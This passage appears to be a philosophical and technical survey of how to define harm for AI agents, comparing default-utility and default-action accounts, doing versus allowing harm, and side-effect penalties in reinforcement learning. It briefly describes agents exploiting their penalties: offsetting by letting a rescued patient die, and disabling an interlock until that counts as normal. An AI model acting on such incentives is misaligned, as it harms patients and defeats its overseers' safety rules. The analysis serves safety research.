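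Without the comparison in H2, an action would harm someone whenever it caused an outcome below the default. The default for a patient, as for anyone, is to be alive and healthy, so if a disease could be cured only temporarily, a successful operation that brought a few good years would count as a harm. The comparison also matters when a full cure is available. In one story, a man called Barney takes pill A on Monday and skips pill B on Tuesday, which leaves him partly cured. Both pills together would have cured him completely, and without pill A nothing would have helped. Taking pill A caused an outcome below full health, but the alternative was no cure at all, so H2 fails and taking pill A did not harm him. Skipping pill B did harm him, because it meets all three conditions.

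### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, attach the baseline to the action instead of the result. They ask how the person would have fared if the agent had taken a default action, such as giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. When we know all the relevant facts, their measure is a subtraction:

harm = max{0, U(outcome of the default action) − U(actual outcome)}

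Benefit is calculated by reversing the subtraction. Taking the maximum with 0 prevents a gain from counting as negative harm. If some facts are unknown, Richens and colleagues average the result over the possibilities, because an agent needs this average to choose under uncertainty.

They deal with the golf clubs by making "keep the clubs" the default, since Alice, who could have given them to Bob, owes him nothing. She kept them, as the default prescribes, so the harm is 0. If Alice were a clerk in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand over the clubs. Keeping them would then do a harm of 1, on a scale where having clubs is worth 1 and lacking them is worth 0.

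Subtraction alone doesn't solve preemption. Suppose Alice robs Bob of his clubs, and Eve would have robbed him a moment later if Alice had not:

- Eve robs = ¬Alice robs
- Bob has clubs = ¬Alice robs ∧ ¬Eve robs

The default is that Alice does not rob Bob. Eve then robs him, so he loses the clubs anyway and the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues therefore also define path-specific harm, which counts the effect of the default action only along the causal links we choose to keep. Along every other link, a variable still receives the value it received when Alice robbed Bob. Here we block the link from Alice to Eve. Eve behaves as if Alice had robbed Bob and leaves him alone, so he keeps his clubs and the harm is 1.

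Blocking that link has the same effect as holding Eve's action at its actual value of 0, which is what makes Alice's theft an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. But H2 requires only one successful way of holding variables fixed, whereas Richens and colleagues leave the analyst to choose the routes.

In the hospital example, let utility be 1 if the patient escapes injury and 0 otherwise, with a default utility of 1. The two definitions give these results for the agent's conduct.

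| Case | With the default utility | Default action | Harm by all routes | Harm by the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain doing | Strict harm | No dose | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Preemption | Strict harm | No dose | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Overdetermination | Strict harm by the two doses together, none by the agent's dose alone | No dose | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Failing to prevent | Strict harm | Silence | 0 | 0 |
| 4, if sounding the alarm is the agent's job | Strict harm | Alarm | 1 | 1 |
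| 5. Removing a protection | Strict harm | Leave the interlock on | 1 | 1 |

Path-specific harm fails in Case 3 because the nurse's dose does not depend on the agent's, so there is no link between them to block. The nurse injures the patient whatever the agent does. Two AI agents that each measured only their own harm would each calculate a harm of 0. A designer could treat the two doses as one joint action whose default is to give neither, which yields a harm of 1. With the other definition, a designer could check for parts of causes or switch to a causal test that counts each dose as a cause by itself. Beckers and colleagues say that most of their analysis carries over to other definitions of actual causation.

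Cases 4 and 5 look the same in the causal model, but a default action distinguishes them by specifying what the agent was supposed to do. A default utility can't naturally distinguish them, because the patient could expect the same freedom from injury in both.

### The car that hit the fence

An action can injure someone and still spare them something worse. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, an autonomous car on a highway is eight seconds away from a stationary car. The autonomous car's manufacturer allows a driver ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the software has no time to hand over control. It steers into the safety fence and injures the driver, Bob. Had it stayed on course, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

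| | Hits fence | Hits stationary car | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The car stays on course | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| It stays on course, "hits stationary car" held at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. The third row establishes H2. H3 fails because, as the second row shows, staying on course would in fact have given him 0. The software therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Harm without strict harm requires at least three possible outcomes, and Beckers and colleagues think it is rare. In such cases the alternative would itself have been a strict harm, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

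Bob replies that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved into the oncoming lane and back again without injuring anyone. In the model, this means giving the steering variable a third value, "alert the driver". If he is right about his driving, that option leads to a utility of 1 with nothing held fixed. All three conditions now hold, and the software strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues say they aim to state exactly where the two sides differ, not to settle the argument. Halpern's advice that a variable should range over the options the defendant had can take the analysis a little further. The software had only two options, but the manufacturer had three, because it removed the alert from the software's list. A model used to decide whether the manufacturer harmed Bob should therefore include the alert as a third value. The same applies to any developer who restricts what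 an AI agent can do and then judges the agent only against the actions that remain.

With "stay on course" as the default action, subtraction gives a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. The harm becomes 0.5 if we block the link from hitting the fence to missing the other car, or if we make "alert the driver" the default and block nothing. Richens and colleagues observe that strict harm is essentially their own measure, computed for every possible default action, with a cut-off at the default utility. That is correct when the alternative would have changed the person's utility, but it doesn't account for ties. In case 2 the patient is injured either way, so subtraction gives 0 whichever action is the default. The dose is still a strict harm, because H3 requires only that the alternative be no worse.

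The options included in the model matter in rescues too. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river. If the model contains only "pull her out" and "let her drown", the rescue does no harm. If it also contains "pull her out without injury", the answer depends on the default. If the default is a rescue without injury, the broken arm is a harm. Beckers and colleagues think one could equally defend drowning as the default, given the state Betty was in, in which case there is no harm.

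### The thief and the merciful shot

Richens and colleagues describe two stories that have the same causal model. In one, Bob has 2 dollars, and Alice notices that Eve, a more effective thief, is about to take both. Alice steals 1 dollar first, which puts Bob on his guard, so Eve cannot rob him. In the other, Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop Eve but has a clear shot at Bob, and kills him painlessly before Eve can begin.

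Write 2 for the best outcome (Bob keeps both dollars, or lives), 1 for what happened, and 0 for the worst (he loses both, or dies under torture). The equations are then identical:

- Alice acts = Eve is present
- Eve acts = Eve is present ∧ ¬Alice acts
- Outcome = 1 if Alice acts, 0 if only Eve acts, 2 if neither does

Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, the philosophers who raised the problem of preventing worse, say that the merciful shot did not harm him. No calculation that uses only the equations and utilities can produce both answers.

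If Alice does nothing, Eve acts and the outcome is 0, so by the total measure Alice did no harm in either story. If we block the link from Alice's act to Eve's, the outcome is 2, so by the path-specific measure she did harm of 1 in both. Richens and colleagues get the intuitive answers by using the path-specific measure for the theft and the total measure for the shot. They justify the switch by Alice's reason for acting, since she fired because of the effect on Eve. That seems a fair account of how people think about the two stories, but it depends on Alice's purpose, which the model has no variable for. It also means that a thief who stole 1 dollar to save Bob's other dollar would be judged by the total measure, and so would have done no harm.

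Under the rival definition, with a default of 2, each act is a harm but not a strict harm. To separate the stories, we would have to change the default. A prisoner who is certain to die could perhaps expect no more than a painless death, which puts the default at 1. The shot then fails H1, while torture, at 0, would still be a harm. The man in the marketplace could expect to keep his 2 dollars, so his default stays at 2. These defaults separate the stories, but it is hard to see why Eve's plan should lower what Bob may expect in one story but not in the other, except to get the answer we already want.

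Beckers and colleagues have less need to separate them, because they regard harm as morally neutral, as when a forest fire harms people. They could say that Alice harmed Bob both times and that only the shot was justified. But the formal verdict, "harm but not strict harm", is then the same for a mercy and a theft, so a rule that permitted every such harm would permit the theft. An agent that follows such a rule needs a further principle about which harms it may do to prevent worse ones. Letting the agent choose the measure case by case would be riskier still, because under the total measure it would be cleared whenever it had prevented something worse.

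### Objections to the default action

When harm is measured against the outcome of a default action, the default action itself never does harm, because subtracting its outcome from itself gives 0. Beckers and colleagues regard this as a flaw. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a standard, very reliable drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, though accidentally. But following the guidelines is the obvious default, so the harm comes out at 0. A default utility avoids this result because it is based on what the patient could expect, which doesn't depend on what the doctor was supposed to do.

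Richens and colleagues answer that the zero means only that the drug was no worse than itself. To measure how harmful the drug was, we should compare it with no treatment, and then the harm is positive. They treat harm as a query that takes a causal model, a utility function, a default action and, optionally, a set of routes. Statisticians who measure the effect of a treatment also have to say what they are comparing it with. The wording of a question often suggests the default. When a doctor neglects to give a treatment that the guidelines require, we compare the neglect with giving the treatment. When a bystander with no duty of care does not give it, we compare that with doing nothing, so the bystander did no harm.

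But someone still has to choose the default, and Beckers and colleagues object that the notion has little purpose if any action can serve as one. Philosophers have a similar dispute. Alastair Norcross holds that the fundamental facts about harm are comparisons between an act and particular alternatives, and that there is no further fact about whether the act harmed someone. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against him because tort law, among other things, needs a definite answer about whether a particular act harmed a particular person. A rule for an AI agent also needs a definite answer, which a relative definition can give only if someone fixes the baseline in advance.

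One option is to always compare the act with doing nothing. Daniel Immerman has proposed that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them during the same period. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025), a critical discussion, reports his argument that this account avoids the preemption problem. On a plain reading, it would not help in case 2, because the nurse gives the dose if the agent does nothing. It is also unclear what doing nothing would be for an agent that runs a pump all day. It could mean leaving the rate alone or shutting off the flow, and one of these might kill the patient. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead argues that each situation raises a question about the person's interests, and that only some of the possible acts are relevant alternatives for that question.

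The choice of routes is open to the same complaint. Beckers and colleagues point out that it gives the modeller another way to tailor the result, and they ask for a principled way of choosing. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians have long measured effects along chosen paths without building the choice into the definition. As a partial guide, they suggest leaving out routes through other agents' actions when asking how harmful an act is in itself. That covers Alice's robbery and case 2. But the merciful shot also counts as harmful under this guide, so they apply it to one kind of question rather than treating it as a general rule.

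### Objections to the default utility

The objection to a default utility is that it counts harmless acts as harms. In Richens and colleagues' extension of the golf-club story, Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing of this, keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. For the robbery to count as a harm by Eve, the default must be that nobody robs Bob. But then Alice harmed him too, because he would not have been robbed if she had given him the clubs. If harm is instead measured against a default action, and Alice's is to keep the clubs, the harm she did is 0.

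In the 2024 journal version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues accept the verdict and deny that it is a mistake. They say that causing someone to lack golf clubs is different from causing someone to be robbed, and that calling the second a harm implies no blame. The reply is consistent, but it limits how the definition can be used. If harm is morally neutral, "do no harm" is not a sensible rule, since Alice would have broken it by keeping her own property. Whoever writes the rule would have to add a separate test for which harms the agent must answer for.

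In a second example, a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. His officer has a duty to rescue him if he can. The first sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the second will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. Yet the first sharpshooter did not shoot, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that the officer attempts the rescue, the second does not shoot either and the soldier lives. H2 therefore holds, and if the default is survival, so does H1. H3 also holds, because the soldier would have been no worse off if the officer had attempted the rescue with nothing held fixed. The officer therefore strictly harmed him. Subtraction gives a harm of 0, as does counting only the direct route. Blocking only the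 link to the first sharpshooter gives a harm of 1, but Richens and colleagues reject that choice as not the one we have in mind.

Beckers and colleagues discuss a simpler relative of this example. Two soldiers await an officer's order to shoot. One will obey, and the other is a spy who will shoot only if the officer doesn't give the order, so the victim dies either way. It sounds right to say that the officer caused the death by giving the order, but much less so to say that the officer caused it by holding back. They suggest that the moral difference between ordering a killing and not ordering it might explain this, but they set the problem aside because it affects theories of causation generally. The problem remains for someone building an agent, whichever theory is at fault, because the agent would count as doing strict harm by staying out of a situation that it could not have improved.

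Using a default utility can also count too little as harm. Suppose Alice steals money from Bob's credit card, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with as much money as he started with, so H1 fails and the theft did him no harm under this definition. Richens and colleagues object that stealing harms the victim whether or not someone else makes up the loss. They can capture this by blocking the causal path through Eve's gift, which makes the harm equal to the sum stolen. To get that figure from a default utility, we would have to assume that Bob expected to have more money than he began with, and that this expected amount rose with the amount Alice stole. Beckers and colleagues reply that the objection confuses harm with wrongdoing.

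A partial answer, which neither side gives, is that Alice may have harmed Eve. Eve has less money than she would have had without the theft. If her default is to keep her money, all three conditions hold for her, so Alice strictly harmed her. An agent that ran the test for everyone affected, not only the immediate victim, could not rely on somebody's generosity to make a theft count as harmless. The gap remains when the money comes from someone who doesn't miss it.

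Sometimes every available choice is a strict harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a person who must decide which of two children will live. Choosing the first child means that the second dies. If we hold the first child's survival fixed and switch the choice, both children live, which no actual choice could achieve. Choosing the first child is therefore a strict harm to the person who chooses, and by symmetry so is choosing the second. They present this result as a difference between their definition and the comparative account. It may be the right description after a tragedy, but it can't guide the choice, because a rule against strict harm forbids both options and doesn't rank them.

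### Choosing and keeping a baseline

The two sides' complaints are easier to weigh once we separate judging an event afterwards from deciding what to do. A patient who had the allergic reaction wants to know whether the drug left them worse off than they could have expected, which is a different question from whether the doctor followed the guidelines. A default utility suits the patient's question. An agent that is about to act needs at least one option that does not break its own rule, and a default action guarantees one because taking it always counts as a harm of 0. Beckers and colleagues object to this feature when judging the doctor, but it is useful here as long as the agent has no say in choosing the default. If the guidelines are bad, the agent will do damage by following them and still record a harm of 0, so somebody else has to check the default against a different baseline.

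Technical work still mostly defines harm by comparing actions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) measure the harm of a decision against a baseline decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about systems that learn by trial and error, compares two actions and counts a person as harmed if the action that is better on average is worse for that person. Neither definition uses a default utility.

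Comparing actions in pairs has a trap of its own, which Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, demonstrate with an invented example. Patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. There are three ways to manage it, with six possible outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1), 5/6 still have latent infection (4) |
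| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant disease (2), 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop less resistant disease (3), 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

A trial cannot show how the same patient would have fared under two treatments, but it does limit the possibilities. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches treatments whenever the change would help at least as many patients as it harms will therefore move from nothing to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But between two thirds and five sixths of patients would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics, so the doctor's final choice is worse than no treatment by the same test.

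Sawant and Stensrud conclude that it is better to compare average utilities, because those comparisons cannot form a circle. If the ranks serve as utilities, all three options average 3.5. But averaging ignores which patients lose. The circle depends on counting patients without regard to how much each one gains or loses, and on changing the baseline at every step, so a less drastic remedy is to keep "no treatment" as the baseline throughout. Strong antibiotics then harm between a third and a half of patients and weak ones between two thirds and five sixths, so the strong ones harm fewer patients and there is no circle. A hospital that told its agent to use the current guidelines as the default action, and rewrote the guidelines after each trial, would be changing the baseline in the way that produces the circle.

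## Separating doing harm from failing to prevent it

A default action gives different answers in case 4, where the agent never sounds the alarm, and case 5, where it switches off the interlock, only because somebody has already decided that the agent may keep silent and must leave the interlock on. Without such a decision, the wording of a rule does not help much. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots may not "by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm", which Richens and colleagues note could mean either causing harm by inaction or failing to provide a benefit.

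### Why the equations cannot separate the two cases

Replacing ¬R with S turns the equation for case 4, D = N ∧ ¬R, into the equation for case 5, D = N ∧ S. The table therefore pairs each value of R with S = 1 − R.

| N in both cases | R in case 4 | S in case 5 | D in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (what happened) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

D has the same value in both cases in every row, so any true statement about an intervention in case 4 translates into a true statement about case 5. The Halpern–Pearl clauses, the NESS test and conditions H1 to H3 use only such statements, the actual values and, for harm, the utilities, so they must give the same verdict in both cases.

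Describing the mechanism in more detail does not distinguish the two cases. Let B mean that something blocks the nurse's dose. Then D = N ∧ ¬B in both cases, with B = N ∧ R in case 4 and B = N ∧ ¬S in case 5. The same substitution still turns one model into the other.

The labels don't reliably separate doing harm from failing to prevent it, even though R = 0 is an absence and S = 1 is an event. The modeller chooses the labels, and it is not always clear which choice is right. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, and ask whether she did something or merely failed to breathe.

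Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, omissions count as causes just as actions do. In one of Halpern's examples, a doctor forgets to treat a sick boy on Monday, and this omission is a cause of the boy still being sick on Tuesday. That seems right, but if the model has a variable for each of the hospital's 100 doctors, the other 99 doctors' failures to treat him are causes too. Halpern's simplest remedy is to leave those doctors out of the model, which works only if the modeller already knows who was supposed to treat the boy.

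Refusing to count omissions as causes creates its own problem. Dowe's *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects* defends a theory on which physical processes, understood in terms of conserved quantities such as energy, must link a cause to its effect. On this theory, someone who does not throw a rock at a window has not caused it to stay intact, and the agent's silence in case 4 is not a cause of the injury. But switching off the interlock sends nothing into the patient's body, so on this theory the agent in case 5 does not appear to cause harm either.

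### Comparing the agent with an inert one

The most obvious addition to the model is a description of the agent doing nothing. An agent then does harm if the harm would not have occurred had it done nothing. It allows harm if the harm would have occurred anyway but the agent could have prevented it. In case 4, doing nothing means staying silent, and the patient is injured, so the agent allowed the harm. In case 5, doing nothing leaves the interlock on and the patient unhurt, so the agent did the harm. Both answers match ordinary usage.

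Philosophers have tried several versions of this test. Shelly Kagan considered asking what would have happened if the agent had never existed, but found a counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance, begs his elder brother for food, and starves when the brother refuses. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and not starved, so by this test the elder brother did the harm, though he clearly only allowed it. Alan Donagan's version avoids this problem by using what would have happened if the agent had been unable to act at that moment.

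Both versions give the wrong answer in Case 2. The nurse would have given the dose if the pump agent had done nothing, so they imply that the agent merely "allowed" the injury, even though it gave the dose. Frances Howard-Snyder made the same objection with an assassin called Sassan, who shoots Victor while a second assassin, Baxter, waits across the street to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, traces the mistake to an assumption that an agent who does or allows harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. She suggests applying the test to the agent's behaviour instead of to the harm. If Sassan had not existed, it would not be true that he pulled the trigger, so pulling it was an action. It would still be true that he did not shoot Baxter, so not shooting Baxter was an inaction.

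Her suggestion combines well with the causal test. A program can first check whether the agent's variable, at its actual value, is a cause of the injury or part of one. If it is, the program can then check whether the variable would have had the same value if the agent had been inert. If so, the agent allowed the harm, and if not, the agent did the harm. This test classifies cases 1, 2, 3 and 5 as "doing" and case 4 as "allowing". The only new information it requires is the inert value of each of the agent's variables.

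When an agent is in continuous control, it is hard to say what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose an agent controls a steady flow of a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure, and stopping the flow would kill the patient within minutes. The patient's kidneys begin to fail, the steady rate becomes toxic, and the agent leaves it unchanged. If doing nothing means leaving the last command in force, the rate would have been the same, so the agent only allowed the injury. If doing nothing means the pump stops, keeping the drug flowing was an action, so the agent did the harm.

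Stopping is also a poor baseline for measuring harm. Our agent could inflict any injury short of death and still leave the patient better off than if it had stopped the pump. The same problem arises for a self-driving car on a mountain bend, which would leave the road if the software stopped steering.

Engineers' design choices can change whether a case counts as doing harm or allowing it. Many safety devices stay engaged only while they receive a regular signal. If the interlock in case 5 needs a signal from the agent every second, the agent can disable it by not sending one, and by the inaction test it has merely allowed the injury. This problem arises less often with people, but Jonathan Bennett gave an example in which a man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Any movement would let her breathe, but he keeps still and she suffocates. Most people would say that he killed her, although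 he did nothing.

A rule that forbids only departures from inaction also encourages the agent to do as little as possible. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing leads to paralysis, because almost anything a person does may set off unforeseeable harm in the distant future. They answer the objection that unforeseeable benefits are just as likely by arguing that doing good has no special moral significance to match that of doing harm, as Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025) report in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Unruh looks for a solution in the risks that people face before the act rather than in the harm that eventually follows.

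### Penalties for side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, ran into the same difficulty from another direction. An agent whose reward covers only its task has no reason to avoid breaking things that the reward does not mention. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for changing the world:

reward = task reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state)

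The number β sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines. Here is how each would treat the pump agent, assuming the penalty accounts for the patient's injury.

| Baseline | What it describes | Case 4 | Case 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world before the agent began | Penalty | Penalty |
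| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | No penalty | Penalty |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent did nothing from this moment on | No penalty | Penalty at the moment of switching off |

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has an incentive to prevent or undo every change, including changes that people want. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In one of their small simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi, but the penalty gives it a reason to take the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. In case 4, the same incentive would make the agent sound the alarm, which is welcome only because the change there is an injury.

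The inaction baseline removes that incentive but creates another, called offsetting. In a second simulated world, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. Once it has the reward, the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, a medical agent with this baseline could save a dying patient, collect its reward, and then have an incentive to let the patient die.

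The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gains nothing by putting it back. The program has to project both futures forward to catch delayed effects, because switching off the interlock injures nobody until the nurse starts the dose. In the simulated worlds, this baseline avoided both faults when the researchers combined it with a penalty for making states harder to reach.

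But restarting the baseline at each step also removes an incentive that the pump agent needs. Suppose the agent switches off the interlock for a test and could switch it back on before the nurse arrives. Doing nothing from this moment on leaves the interlock off, so leaving it off adds no further penalty. Philosophers discuss a similar case in which someone poisons a teapot in the morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it in the afternoon. Keeping quiet now is somewhere between killing and an ordinary failure to rescue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jason Hanna's judgement that the poisoner must warn this one victim even if the alternative is to save five strangers from drowning. A stepwise baseline gives an agent no such extra reason to repair what it did earlier.

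Later work has mostly changed what the penalty measures. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing for one step. *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2020) rewards the agent for keeping possible later tasks achievable. It excludes tasks that would have been unachievable under a default policy, such as doing nothing, and proves that in environments without randomness this removes the incentive to interfere. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari and colleagues, 2022) instead adds an estimate of how well others in the environment will do in future to the agent's reward. The agent then takes the patient's welfare into account without a definition of inaction, but it treats cases 4 and 5 alike, because the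 silence and the disabled interlock damage the patient's prospects equally.

### Duties and normal behaviour

If inaction is too unclear to serve as a standard, a designer can use a default action based on the agent's duties. Case 5 then counts as harm, and case 4 counts only if the agent had a duty to sound the alarm. This works for an agent in continuous control because a protocol can specify the correct infusion rate for a patient with failing kidneys, whether or not reaching that rate requires a new command.

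However, the list of duties shows whether the agent broke a duty, not whether it did harm or allowed it. If sounding the alarm is the agent's job, both cases are breaches and the list no longer separates them. Parents who fail to feed their child commit a terrible wrong by allowing a death, while someone who kills in self-defence does harm but may do nothing wrong. Whoever writes the list has also already made the moral judgement that the computation was supposed to deliver. Halpern and Hitchcock point out a related circularity. If the norm is "don't cause problems", nobody can tell whether an action violated it before deciding what the action caused. "Do no harm" therefore can't be one of the duties that define the default. A hospital's written protocols can supply the duties instead, but a general-purpose assistant often has no such list.

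Halpern and Hitchcock treat duties more flexibly, as one of the factors that determine what is normal. They call each complete assignment of values to the model's variables a world, and order worlds by normality, writing s ⪰ s′ when s is at least as normal as s′. Some worlds may be incomparable. Frequency, moral rules, conventions and proper functioning can all contribute to the ordering. They require the world that AC2 uses, in which the outcome does not occur, to be at least as normal as the actual one.

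In case 4, the actual world is N = 1, R = 0, D = 1, and the test needs the world N = 1, R = 1, D = 0, in which the alarm sounds. If silence is typical for the agent, that world is less normal than the actual one, so the silence is not a cause. In case 5, the test needs the world in which the interlock is on. If the interlock is normally on, that world is more normal than the actual one, so switching it off is a cause. The two cases have the same equations, but their verdicts can differ because their normality orderings do.

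The ordering can also rank causes by comparing the most normal world that each cause's test can use. If silence and an alarm are equally normal in case 4, the silence is a cause, but a lesser one than the nurse's mistake, because a world without the mistake is more normal than a world with both the mistake and an alarm.

This also resolves the example of the hundred doctors. Halpern assumes that doctors typically treat their assigned patients and not anyone else's. A world in which the boy's own doctor treats him is then more normal than the actual world, and a world in which a different doctor treats him is less normal, so only his own doctor's failure to treat him counts as a cause.

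Halpern and Hitchcock use different orderings to represent the positions in a long-running disagreement about omissions. In their example, a neighbour does not water a homeowner's flowers in hot weather, and the flowers die. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that the neighbour's omission is a cause, which amounts to treating absences as always typical. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept it as a cause, which amounts to treating watering as no less normal than not watering, though this makes every other neighbour's omission a cause as well. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. The same program can reproduce all of these views if given different orderings, so it cannot be used to decide which one a pump agent should follow.

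Halpern grants that this gives the modeller a great deal of freedom. A modeller can make any causal claim false by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world the test could use. The role of frequency is particularly worrying for a safety rule, because if the agent switches off the interlock every night, an interlock that is off becomes typical, and switching it off stops being a cause of the injuries that follow. Jonathan Livengood similarly asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether a neighbour in the flowers example could avoid moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. They suspect that such a neighbour would be no less culpable, but that people might see the neighbour as less of a cause. A designer can avoid the problem by basing the ordering on written protocols and excluding data about what the agent usually does.

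Copying a legal doctrine that the ordering can represent would be just as risky. If Anne carelessly spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, the law counts Anne's act as a cause of the fire, but not if Bob throws the cigarette in maliciously. By this standard, an agent that disabled a safeguard shortly before a deliberate attack would not have caused the damage, even if the safeguard was meant to resist such attacks.

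### Production and dependence

Another proposal, from Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation*, is that the word "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. The but-for test detects dependence. An event produces an outcome if it helps to bring that outcome about. Hall holds that production is transitive, that an unbroken chain of events through space and time connects a producer to what it produces, and that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature. An outcome can depend on an omission but cannot be produced by one.

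This explains why case 2 seemed puzzling. The agent's dose produces the injury, but the injury does not depend on the dose. In case 4, the injury depends on the silence, which produces nothing. In case 5, the example of double prevention, the injury depends on switching off the interlock but is not produced by it. No chain of events runs from the switch to the patient's body, because the drug comes from the line that the nurse started. A rule against *producing* harm would therefore group case 5 with case 4.

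Hall's diagrams suggest a rough way to compute this. They show events as neurons, with separate arrows for stimulating and inhibiting other neurons. A program could look for a path of stimulating arrows, along which every neuron fires, from the agent's act to the injury. It would find such a path in cases 1, 2 and 3. In case 4 it would find no act to start from, and in case 5 it would find two inhibiting arrows in a row. But the model must already distinguish events from absences, which the equations alone do not do. A ban on producing harm would also still allow the agent to disable safety systems.

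Skow (2023), in *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, divides these cases by timing. Disabling a protection causes the outcome if the protection is already preventing it, but not if the protection has yet to start doing so. On this view, an agent that switches off the interlock after the nurse has pressed "start", while the interlock is holding back the drug, causes the injury, but an agent that switches it off an hour earlier does not. Skow argues that this distinction sorts the standard philosophical examples correctly, but a safety rule built on it would reward an agent for disabling protections early.

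### Events and states in action languages

Planning programs already track what changes and what stays the same, using an action language that distinguishes events from fluents (properties that can change over time). An event such as "the agent switches off the interlock" has conditions and effects, and a fluent such as "the interlock is on" normally keeps its value until an event changes it.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) use an action language to check an agent's choices against moral rules in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, which continues earlier work by Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia. They object that most earlier programs of this kind took one of two shortcuts. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people and kills one, some programs made the death a built-in effect of pulling the lever, which makes pulling it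 look like shooting someone. Others compared the world before and after and attributed every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley was diverted, this method would attribute that death to the agent too.

Their alternative is to model pulling the lever as moving only the trolley, and to trace the deaths back through the events with a version of Wright's NESS test that can handle simultaneous events. In one of their examples, a loudspeaker factory pollutes a lake enough to leave a village without drinking water, and a few hours later a medicine factory with a broken treatment plant releases the same amount of pollution. Only the loudspeaker factory is a cause in this case, but if both factories start production at the same time, both are causes.

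Tracing can also separate cases 4 and 5. In case 5, the nurse's dose reaches the patient only if the interlock is off, and the trace leads from that condition to the agent switching it off. In case 4, the dose reaches the patient only if no alarm is sounding. No alarm has sounded since the start, so the trace ends in the initial state without reaching any act by the agent. Tracing requires a record of the state before the agent acted, which the original equations left out.

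The result still depends on how the programmer writes the events. Some trolley programs make "doing nothing" an action whose effect is five deaths. A programmer could likewise give the pump agent a "wait" action whose effect is the injury, which would make case 4 doing harm by definition. The interlock that needs a signal every second poses the opposite problem, because it lapses by itself when the signal stops, so the trace leads to something the agent did not do.

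### Turning the philosophers' criteria into tests

Unruh observes that doing and allowing harm may make the same difference to the outcome, so the distinction must lie in how the agent contributes to it. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of that contribution, most of them precise enough to apply to the hospital case.

Philippa Foot distinguishes doing harm from allowing it by how the agent relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm if it starts the sequence or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped, and allows harm if it removes an obstacle to the sequence or fails to stop it. The nurse started the sequence in cases 4 and 5, so on the usual reading of Foot the agent allowed the injury both times. Computing this requires knowing which events form the sequence and whether the sequence was independent of the agent. Woollard considers Foot's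 account the most promising but incomplete, because it does not explain what independence means. It can't mean causal independence, since in most cases the harm would not have occurred if the agent had behaved differently.

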